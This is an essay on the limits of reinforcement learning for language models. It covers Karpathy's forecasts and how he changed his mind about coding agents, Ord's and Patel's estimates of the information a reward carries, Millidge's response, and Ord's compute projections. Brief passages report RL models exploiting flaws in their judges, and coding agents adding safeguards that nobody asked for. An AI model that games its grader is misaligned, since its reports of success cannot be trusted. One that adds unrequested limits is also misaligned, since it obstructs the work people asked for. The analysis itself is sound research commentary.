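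Repeatedly training models on model output makes this worse. As a simplified example, suppose a model produces a certain joke 1% of the time, and a new model is trained on 100 of its jokes. The chance that the rare joke is missing from those 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, nothing trains the new model to produce it, and later rounds won't bring it back. Even if every joke in the training data is fine, only the most common ones are left after enough rounds.

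RL also trains a model on its own writing, and it works at least for problems with a checkable answer. For those problems, the grading program supplies information the model did not have about which attempts were right. When a model reflects on a chapter, nothing outside the model corrects what it writes.

Karpathy gave no measurements of collapse. He first said the problem might have no fundamental solution, since people collapse too, with adults returning to the same thoughts while children still say things that shock them. A few minutes later he said he did not know whether it was fundamental. He thought one could probably reward a model for variety, though he had not done the experiments, and said too much of this would make the model drift into rare words or a language of its own. He also thought companies had little reason to try, because most of what they sell doesn't need variety.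 Patel added that RL penalizes models for being creative. If they are right, some of the collapse comes from what companies have chosen to train for.

Karpathy also sees models' ability to memorize as an obstacle. A model can recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He thinks people benefit from their weaker memory because it forces them to look for patterns. He hopes for a cognitive core, a model with most of its facts removed that would look up the ones it lacked. It might need only a billion weights, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of 2025.

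He expected this work on review and reflection to produce a major update to the algorithms, and guessed that the field needed "three or four or five more, something like that". He said he had read only abstracts. He thought the ideas were good but had not seen anyone show convincingly that one of them worked at the scale of a leading company, though the companies would not necessarily say if they had.

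Even with these advances, Karpathy expected that in ten years researchers would still be training giant neural networks by making small corrections to their weights, with better data and chips. He had once rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits and found that 33 years of newer algorithms halved its error. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together, and that no one of them dominates.

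### The decade and its basis

Karpathy's forecast was about agents that a person would choose over an employee or an intern. When Patel asked what stood in the way, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle images and sound well enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what someone told them. He said, "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues."

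Patel asked why agents would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition, drawn from about 15 years in research and industry and from seeing how people's predictions in the field turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy had mostly seen people pursue agents too early. Around 2013 researchers began training networks with RL to play Atari games, and for several years much of the field, including the young OpenAI, worked on games. Karpathy now calls this a misstep. He never saw how games would lead to something like an accountant. His own attempt at an office-work agent that operated web pages was also premature. He concluded from both efforts that certain things have to be in place before agents can work, and he suspected some were still missing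 in 2025.

His two guesses are consistent, though he didn't derive one from the other. He said that turning base models into assistants took two to three years. At that pace, three to five more advances would take six to fifteen years.

He also gave a reason that is easier to test. Coding agents had been of little help in building nanochat, which he released shortly before the interview. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code build a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish, and the project took him a little over a month. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight chips during training, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he did not need and used outdated functions. He found them "not net useful" for the core of the project, though they were good at routine code and at rewriting one component in Rust, a language he knew less well,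 where he had tests to catch mistakes. For most of his work he preferred autocomplete, which finishes a line after the programmer types the first few letters.

Patel pointed out that this mattered for forecasts of very fast progress, which assume that AI will soon take over AI research. Nanochat is a small piece of that work. Karpathy agreed, and said that models were not very good at code that nobody had written before, which was "why my timelines are a bit longer".

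Patel's headline, "AGI is still a decade away", goes beyond this exchange. Karpathy defines AGI as OpenAI did in its early days, as a system that can do any economically valuable task, including physical work, at least as well as a person. He considers leaving out physical work a major concession, and guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is work that people could do from home. An agent that could replace an office intern would therefore fall well short of AGI by his definition.

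Karpathy also did not expect a sudden change when such agents arrived. He imagined a call centre where AI took 80% of the calls, while each person supervised five AIs and handled the remaining calls. He thought economic growth would stay at about 2% a year, as it had through the arrival of computers and the iPhone. Mowshowitz agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature at the least. He thought the phrase was defensible for programming, but that even there it confused more than it helped.

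### From "not net useful" to no typing

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within about ten weeks. On 26 December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). He compared the change in his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake, and thought he might become ten times as productive if he learned to use the new tools properly.

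The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports on a January post in which Karpathy said he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the shares were reversed in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. In his view, Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

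He now called the agents a huge improvement on balance, though he still saw many of the same faults. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they wrote far too much code, sometimes a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He compared their errors to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" and advised people to watch the agents closely. That comparison matters because his test in October had been whether one would hire an agent as an intern.

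The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he went further in February. He said agents barely worked before December but had since become reliable, because the models were better and could stay on a task for longer. He had described a video dashboard to an agent in plain English, and the agent finished it in 30 minutes. He said the same project would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He added that agents still needed a person to supply direction, judgement, taste and ideas.

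By March, Karpathy had said on the No Priors podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). He described himself as being in a "state of psychosis" as he tried to find out what was possible.

The most important change for Karpathy's forecast was in AI research. He had spent months tuning the training setup of a small GPT-2-type model by hand. Then he let an agent work on it for one night, and it found adjustments he had missed (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*). Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days. Five months earlier, he had given models' weakness at this kind of work as a reason for longer timelines. That reason is now much weaker, but it still holds to some extent, because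 an agent can tune a training setup by trying many small changes and keeping those that improve a measured score, without having a new idea about how models should learn.

In May he took a job that depends on the same capability. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he had joined Anthropic's pre-training team to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He has since made his statements as an employee of a company that sells agents, but he reversed his position earlier, while he was working independently.

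### His view of reinforcement learning in 2026

Karpathy's later remarks on RL are mostly about which tasks have a reward at all. They also explain something he could not in October 2025, when Patel pointed out that most of the revenue from language models came from programming and that he had trouble getting them to do other text-only work, such as rewriting transcripts. Their friend Andy Matuschak had tried everything from examples in the prompt to fine-tuning, but could not get a model to write good flashcard questions. Karpathy suggested that code is more structured than ordinary prose, but admitted that he did not have a very good answer.

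In April 2026 Karpathy gave a better explanation for models' uneven abilities, according to *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Companies can use RL to train models on code because code either passes its tests or fails them, but nobody can write such a test for good prose or good advice. He added that companies also put their effort where the revenue is. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a 2026 talk, attributes the same view of RL to him, with the example of a model that is superb at code and mathematics but gives foolish advice on whether to walk the 50 metres to a car wash.

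If work other than programming lags because companies have neglected it, they can catch up by spending more. But if it lags because no program can check the results, companies need good judges, and Karpathy had described in 2025 how RL exploits judges' flaws. He has sounded more worried about this second problem. On No Priors in March, he doubted that the gains in programming would carry over smoothly, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

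Karpathy does not seem to have taken back his criticism that RL is noisy. The progress of 2026 makes it less important in fields where results can be checked reliably, because companies there could evidently tolerate the noise or had found ways to reduce it. They publish so little that nobody outside can tell which, or whether one of the three to five advances he mentioned has already happened.

Karpathy also appears neither to have repeated nor withdrawn his estimate that agents need a decade. By his own test, whether an agent can do the work of an intern who needs supervision, the estimate now looks far too long for programming. His latest account of other work is mixed. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* quotes an October 2026 post in which he wrote that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". He put the number of people who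 use the leading models professionally in programming and mathematics at about 20 million. His rough estimate was that 5,000 people had access to the strongest systems inside AI companies, where thousands of agents could finish in weeks what would have taken top experts years.

He wrote that a "small sliver of professionals" were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". This only partly reversed his earlier view. He had told Patel a year earlier that the curve would become "extremely vertical" and that economic growth would still stay at 2%, but he had misjudged how soon agents would become useful to him. He has said much less about when agents will remember what a colleague told them last week, which he had also expected to take a decade.

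## Ord and Patel: how little information a reward carries

Karpathy compared RL to sucking supervision through a straw. Four weeks earlier, Ord had published an estimate of how little information a model gets from a reward, and in November 2025 Patel argued that for most of training it gets even less. Both measured this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that something with probability $p$ has happened provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance provides 3 bits and a certain event provides none.

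### Three bits per token, one bit per episode

In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord began with how much information a model can get from each token of text in pre-training. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so an untrained model gains roughly 16 bits from seeing the next token. A model that predicts only from how common each token is gains about 11 bits. For most of pre-training, though, the model can partly predict the next token from the preceding text, and Ord estimated that it gains about 3 bits per token.

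In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit per episode, however long the episode is. Ord took his first length from DeepSeek-R1. Its original version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. An episode of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, so pre-training provides

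$$\frac{3 \text{ bits}}{1/10{,}000 \text{ bits}} = 30{,}000$$

times as much information for each token the model processes.

Agents need longer episodes. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. With that limit, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that the model needed to write about a million tokens. At one bit per million tokens, the ratio rises to 3,000,000, above his headline range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. For tasks that last a month, he quoted the writer Steve Newman, who called one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress."

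Ord checked his figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he took to have about $10^{12}$ weights of roughly 30 bits each and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. That also comes to 3 bits per token, a match that surprised him but seems to be a coincidence. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab study by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 had room for 0.2 bits per token. Schulman also puts the typical surprise in training text at around 1 bit per token, a third of Ord's figure. The argument does not depend on the exact number, because even at 0.2 bits, pre-training provides 2,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does with the shorter episodes, and 200,000 times as much as it does with the longer ones.

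### Patel's second factor

Patel thought that episode length was only half the problem. He split the efficiency of learning into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}.$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A sample is one graded attempt in RL, and one token with its right answer in supervised learning, which includes pre-training. Long episodes make the first factor, samples per FLOP, small for RL. The second, bits per sample, depends on the pass rate $p$.

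To isolate the second factor, Patel imagined an answer only one token long. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is", and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In supervised learning, the training program supplies the word "blue", and the model learns a lot because it did not expect it. In RL the model has to guess. It tries "halcyon" and finds out that this is wrong, then tries "serendipity", and may go on like this for about 100,000 guesses. The formulas are

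$$\text{supervised: } -\log_2 p \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The RL formula averages over success and failure, weighting each by its probability.

| Pass rate $p$ | Supervised, bits per sample | RL, bits per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success in RL would also provide 6.6 bits, but only about one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each failure provides about 0.015 bits, because failure was already very likely. At a pass rate of 0.001%, a company would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Patel added that the updates become erratic at low pass rates, because most batches contain no success and change the model very little, while the occasional batch with a success causes a large jump.

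The two factors multiply. In RL with episodes of 10,000 tokens and a pass rate of 1%, the model gets 0.000008 bits per token, about 370,000 times less than Ord's 3 bits.

Patel plotted the two formulas twice. On an ordinary axis, with pass rates from 0 to 1, RL seems to learn reasonably well, since each attempt provides at least half a bit of information at any pass rate between 11% and 89%. The second plot uses a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold improvement takes up the same width. Going from one in 100,000 to 100% takes five such steps, and the range from 11% to 89% covers less than one of them. On this plot, RL seems to learn well only at the very end, when the model is already good.

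The second plot assumes that every tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computing power. Patel took this from scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. Those laws describe errors in predicting text and do not directly give a pass rate on tasks. A power law would also make each tenfold improvement multiply the total computing power by a constant, rather than add a constant amount. If the pass rate rose in proportion to computing power, for example, nine tenths of the computing power would go into the last step, from 10% to 100%, where RL gets most of its information. Patel's broader claim still holds, since a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from RL, but the plot is a poor guide to how much of training that affects.

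Both plots also wrongly show RL ahead of supervised learning above 50%. At 90%, the formulas give 0.15 bits for supervised learning and 0.47 for RL. But the 0.15 is only what the model learns when its favoured answer is correct, while the 0.47 is an average that includes the cases where it is wrong. The comparable average for supervised learning is at least 0.47, because a model that is given the right answer can also tell whether its guess was right.

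RL becomes inefficient again when the pass rate is very high. At a pass rate of 99%, each attempt provides 0.08 bits of information, the same as at 1%. Ord mentioned this in a footnote because many practical uses require a success rate above 99%, so a company may have to keep training a model on tasks it can nearly always do.

### What the bit count leaves out

Ord conceded that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from each token, and that it may learn much less than that from text. But he argued that the gap between pre-training and RL is too wide for this to close. If a model learned as little per token in pre-training as RL permits in million-token episodes, it would finish pre-training with less than one bit of real information for every 100,000 weights.

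A reward can also indicate more than success or failure. Ord noted that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a score for partial success.

Ord and Patel both acknowledged that some bits are worth more than others. Ord's example of a nearly worthless one was the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is almost always useful. Patel pointed out that text on the internet may explain how to do a task but rarely includes the thinking someone used to notice and correct a mistake. RL can teach a model to correct its own mistakes. But Patel added that these valuable bits are available only when the model already succeeds fairly often.

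In practice, the pass rate usually stays in the useful range. No company runs RL on an untrained model, and Patel himself described ways to keep the rate in that range. Pre-training and longer thinking both raise it before RL begins. A company can also start with easy problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. In games, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time. At a steady 50%, Patel's second factor causes no loss, and only Ord's problem with long episodes remains.

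If all episodes had the same length, the small amount of information in each reward would only multiply the computation needed for every gain by a constant, shifting the curve of progress without flattening it. But episodes tend to get longer. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows answers growing from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in computation allows only ten times as many episodes.

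### Millidge: few bits, but the right ones

Even with these qualifications, RL works better than the bit count would lead one to expect. In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge observed that RL can bring a language model from barely managing a task to near perfection in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. He noted that large gains sometimes appear within ten updates, while ten updates of pre-training achieve practically nothing. Millidge had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning. He offers his explanation for these fast gains as a hypothesis.

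Millidge first rules out the data as the explanation. A company can collect a model's successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, which gives it a signal on every token of the same text. If the number of bits determined how well a model learned, this would easily beat RL, but Millidge reports that it does worse. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by Kevin Lu, includes a related experiment in which Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open models, got worse at following instructions after training on its own unfiltered answers.

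Since the text is the same, Millidge concludes that the difference must be in the objective. Imitation trains a model to predict every token, including phrasing irrelevant to solving the problem, so most of the bits it provides are noise for any particular task. The reward provides only one bit, but it is about exactly what the company wants the model to do.

Karpathy had described the same training signal as noise. That is compatible with Millidge's point that the grade itself is relevant, because the noise comes from applying the grade to every token of an attempt.

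Millidge compares RL with the end of pre-training, when companies reduce the size of each update. This averages out noise, and the model's error suddenly drops. That improvement is spread thinly over everything in the training text, whereas RL concentrates a similar improvement on the few tasks that earn a reward.

In his account, the shortage of bits still limits how far RL can take a model. RL can perfect a skill that is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but it cannot teach a model language from scratch, and programs that learned Atari games from nothing needed enormous amounts of play. For the same reason, he says, companies have come to rely on mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as operating software. Mid-training raises the pass rate before RL begins, but someone has to find or produce the examples,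 so part of the work of teaching a new skill happens outside RL.

### How little of the model has to change

If RL adds only a few well-chosen bits, it should be possible to confine its effects to a very small part of the model. Schulman had tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*, days after Ord's essay appeared. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix $W$ of the model's weights as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

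$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column, $A$ is a single row, and $\gamma$ is a fixed constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, that leaves about 3 million numbers to train.

On two sets of maths problems, RL with rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak score as RL on all the weights. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for LoRA and full training, and similar scores on contest problems from outside the training set. In supervised learning, small adapters fell behind full training once the training set contained more information than they could store.

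Schulman had predicted the result by counting bits much as Ord did. One of his experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provide at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million numbers available to store them. He applied the same count to R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL but without worked examples. Its 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

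Even these totals are too high. The grade depends only on the final answer, so attempts that end in the same answer get the same grade. If 32 attempts produce 32 different answers, at most one is right, so there are 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits of information. At that rate, the experiment's 10,000 problems supplied only roughly 50,000 bits about the right answers.

An update can change billions of weights and still carry no more than a bit of information from the grader, as Schulman explains in the same Thinking Machines Lab study. In the policy-gradient formula, each attempt's factor $R_i - b$ multiplies a direction with billions of components. The training program can compute that direction from the model's own output before anyone grades it, so only the factor carries information from the grader. If that factor can take $B$ different values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits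 about what the grader rewards, whatever the size of the model.

Schulman warned that this limit may hold only for policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict what it observes, as Sutton recommends, could learn much more from each episode. The proof also fits maths problems better than agentic tasks. An agent that runs its program and reads an error message learns something about the task before it is graded. Its next steps depend on that message, so the direction of the update may also carry information.

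In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the trainable part much further. They used a few numbers to set the strength of fixed, random changes throughout a model. With 13 numbers (26 bytes), RL raised the score of a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and generally needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

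The jump from 76% probably exaggerates the gain. In the paper's second set of experiments, the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before RL and 92% after training 13 numbers, so some of the first improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed larger adapters. The harder tests are better evidence. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the Qwen model's average score on six sets of maths problems from 40% to 50%. That was two thirds of the improvement from letting RL change every weight, which raised the score to 55%.

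Nobody could fit instructions for solving contest problems into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and RL made it use that ability more reliably. Ord was therefore right that RL puts very little new information into a model, at least in mathematics, and Millidge was right that a very small amount can bring a large gain. This is much less certain for a month of office work, because a pre-trained model may be further from knowing how to do it.

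### Methods with more signal per episode

Both Ord and Patel left room for methods that get more than one bit out of an episode. Karpathy had described one obstacle, which is that a model trained to please a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. On-policy distillation gets around part of this by using a stronger model as a teacher and never asking it for a score. The student model writes its own attempt. The teacher then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the policy-gradient formula, every token now gets its own factor:

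$$A_{i,t} = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 0.5%, the factor is −4.6, and the student becomes less likely to write that token at that point. If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is zero and the token causes no change.

Lu's study illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, and almost none to the wrong final answer, since it follows from that reasoning. Penalizing individual words in this way is a form of the credit assignment that a single grade cannot provide.

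On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. The Qwen3 team started with a small model that scored 55% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In Lu's own experiment, on-policy distillation raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computing he estimated it would take to get there by imitating more of a teacher's solutions.

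Thinking Machines Lab also ran a more direct test, in which Lu trained a model with RL and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computing power. When Lu trained the copy on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, it still came close to the teacher's AIME score.

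A saving of 50 to 100 times is large, but far smaller than the difference in bits, which should be a factor of thousands when attempts are thousands of tokens long. Part of the saving also came from shorter attempts and smaller batches. The number of bits in a training signal is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a model will improve, even when the task and the model stay the same.

The comparison also leaves out the computing power needed to produce the teacher. Lu thinks most of the computing power in RL goes into searching for strategies that work, after which another model can learn the winning strategy with little computation. Distillation cannot replace that search when no model yet knows how to do the task. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) accordingly recommend, in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, using sparse rewards on models strong enough to discover better behaviour,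 then using a teacher's token-by-token signal to pass that behaviour to a smaller model.

Companies seem to be adopting something like this. *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a set of personal notes and so a weak source, lists the Chinese models MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those that learned from several teacher models. According to the notes, the subject of each prompt determined which teacher was used. If they are correct, a company can train separate specialists with RL and then combine their skills in one model.

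*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, even with a higher-scoring teacher, the method works only if teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already seen in training. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of another paper, reports that token-by-token grading is also surprisingly brittle on long tasks. This is a serious drawback because a single final grade gives the least information on long tasks.

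Distillation may also help with the forgetting that Sutton and Javed worry about. Lu trained a Qwen3 model on his company's internal documents, mixed with ordinary conversations. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. After he used the original model as a teacher, the instruction score recovered to 83% and the document score rose to 41%. This shows that a model can learn new facts and recover most of what it lost, but it is still far from an assistant that learns continually from its work, since a person has to decide when to run each stage.

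Written feedback is another possible source of signal. A comment such as "You divided by zero in line three" identifies the error, which a failing grade does not. One way to use the comment is to put it in the prompt along with the model's own attempt. The probabilities the model then gives each token in that attempt can serve as the teacher's probabilities in the formula above, so the model needs no stronger teacher. *Knowledge Distillation*, an online primer, lists several methods in which a model teaches itself, along with OpenClaw-RL ("Train Any Agent Simply by Talking"). It also lists the risk that advice specific to one case may not turn into a skill the model can use without that advice. For example, a model could learn to avoid dividing by zero in one program and still do it in the next.

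### Ord's prediction of narrow gains

Ord had to reconcile his estimate with the obvious success of RL in 2025. His best guess was that the small amount of information in a reward limits the breadth of what a model learns but not the depth. He pointed to Google DeepMind's game-playing programs. Its Atari agents became far better than people at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. A program that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses.

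By contrast, for every subject a company had in mind, pre-training also taught its models about thousands of others. Ord mentions fashion advice, the politics of the Ming dynasty and Harry Potter fan fiction. A better score on one test therefore usually came with improvements that nobody had tested for. The public kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the companies had not known about.

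In his Oxford AIGI essay, Ord predicted that this would happen much less as companies relied more on RL. He expected models to make large gains on the tasks they practised, limited gains elsewhere, and fewer unexpected abilities. He also expected progress on targeted tests to mean less than it once did. He called this prediction a hypothesis.

Patel suggested a more specific mechanism for why models that excel in programming contests still leave obvious bugs in ordinary code. A successful attempt earns the same reward whether it used a sound general method or matched the problem to a familiar trick. Suppose that 30 of a hundred attempts use the trick and two use the general method. Both approaches succeed half the time, and all other attempts fail. The average reward is then 0.16, and the total push toward the trick is 30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 10.2, against 0.68 for the general method. The trick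 spreads because the model already tried it more often. Patel worried that longer tasks might not correct this.

Millidge also expects uneven abilities, but for a different reason. He thinks neither RL nor pre-training generalizes very far. On this view, pre-training only seems to generalize widely because predicting text from the whole internet amounts to practising a huge variety of small tasks. RL is narrow because companies reward a narrow set of tasks, and rewarding a broader set would produce broader gains even with one bit of information per episode.

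Some evidence complicates the narrowness claim. Morris and colleagues cite studies in which RL carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. A small change to a model leaves most of its general ability in place, so the limited information in RL rewards may even help protect the broad abilities gained in pre-training. That would distinguish language models from the Atari agents, which had no such abilities. But Ord's prediction was about whether models would gain unexpected new abilities, not whether they would keep old ones.

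An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by training a model on the same few tasks with feedback that carries more information. If gains are narrow because the reward carries too little information, the model should improve more widely. If they are narrow because of the choice of tasks, the model should only make the same narrow gains with less training, and companies would have to add more kinds of work.

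## Ord: the compute that further reinforcement learning would need

In October 2025, a month after his essay on information, Ord published an estimate of how much computing power further RL would take. This time he used OpenAI's charts, so the estimate does not depend on counting bits.

### Two slopes

Ord began with OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME scores, one for RL and one for inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could see that both axes were logarithmic and that each covered about a hundredfold increase. His November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a labelled version of the charts that confirms this.

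On both charts the points lie close to a straight line, but the line for RL is about half as steep. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic axis, a line half as steep needs twice as many tenfold increases to climb the same distance. Ord concluded that RL would have to grow 10,000 times to take the score from 20% to 80%. If $F_{\text{inf}}$ is the factor by which inference must grow for some gain, the factor for RL is

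$$F_{\text{RL}} = F_{\text{inf}}^{\,s}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{slope for inference}}{\text{slope for RL}} \approx 2.$$

Ord checked this over a longer range using a chart from the launch of o3. As RL compute grew by a factor of 10,000, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. This is the best evidence in the essay because it covers the whole range without extrapolation.

The rule also predicts that ten times as much RL improves scores as much as using about three times as many tokens, since the square root of 10 is about 3. OpenAI's o3 had roughly ten times the RL of o1, and it matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. Ord could say only that this result would fit another tenfold increase in RL.

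The slope for inference has broader support than the slope for RL. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on AIME, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The RL training curves all come from one company and one mathematics contest. Ord argued that the other leading companies were probably not doing notably better, because their models were about as good as OpenAI's.

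### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

Ord then asked how much RL would match one generation of GPT models, which had meant roughly a hundredfold increase in pre-training. He cited two estimates of how training trades off against inference, one by Andy Jones from work on board games and one by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Both put a hundredfold increase in training at about a thousandfold increase in inference. Squaring that gives the figure for RL:

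$$10^2 \text{ (pre-training)} \;\approx\; 10^3 \text{ (inference)} \;\approx\; (10^3)^2 = 10^6 \text{ (RL)}.$$

Only the exponent of 2 comes from language-model training curves, which span a factor of 10,000 in compute. Ord borrowed the exchange rate between training and inference and assumed that the slope for RL would hold for another factor of a million. He called the combination an educated guess.

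Small errors in the ratio change the estimate a lot because the ratio is part of an exponent. In Ord's rounded figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL, a ratio of about 1.8. Using 1.8 instead of 2 lowers the estimate from a million to about 250,000.

Even a 250,000-fold increase in compute would be out of reach. Ord illustrated a million-fold increase with xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI. xAI would have to replace each GPU with five data centres as large as its existing one, then run them on five years of the world's electricity production.

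### Why the early increases were cheap

Scaling up RL had been inexpensive so far because companies started with so little of it. The table below shows how a tenfold increase in RL changes the total cost of training, with the cost of pre-training set at 1.

| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after | Total grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
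| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Each row brings the same improvement, according to the straight lines on OpenAI's charts. Ord estimated that companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. According to xAI, Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

Ord therefore expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November preprint he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

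After that, Ord expected gains from compute to come mainly from longer answers. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. In his example, an early reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its base model.

Ord also thought that longer answers give a model more time but don't make it more intelligent. He wrote in October that the industry "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". When a reader questioned this, he agreed that it sounded stronger than he had intended. The wording in the preprint is "may be losing".

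### Objections from readers

In an online discussion of the essay, one reader asked whether xAI could have gotten the same results by letting the pre-RL version of Grok 4 think a hundred times longer. The reader doubted it, because RL seems to raise the level at which further thinking stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, and considered this its main benefit. But he pointed out that companies then have to pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning.

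The same reader expected customers to cover the cost, since a model that can do longer tasks does more valuable work. Ord thought this might be true for some industrial uses, such as programming, but not for consumer use. Many people pay a little under a dollar a day for a chatbot, and a thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to nearly $1,000 a day. He guessed that most would pay no more than about $10 a day. In that case, inference could grow tenfold once, and after that only as fast as its price fell.

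Another reader objected that Ord's earlier argument about bits did not explain his charts, because a constant inefficiency would not flatten the line for RL. Ord conceded that the theory did not quite fit. He calculated that longer episodes could explain why RL needs a 100-fold increase in compute for every tenfold increase in pre-training, but his estimate implies a 1,000-fold increase.

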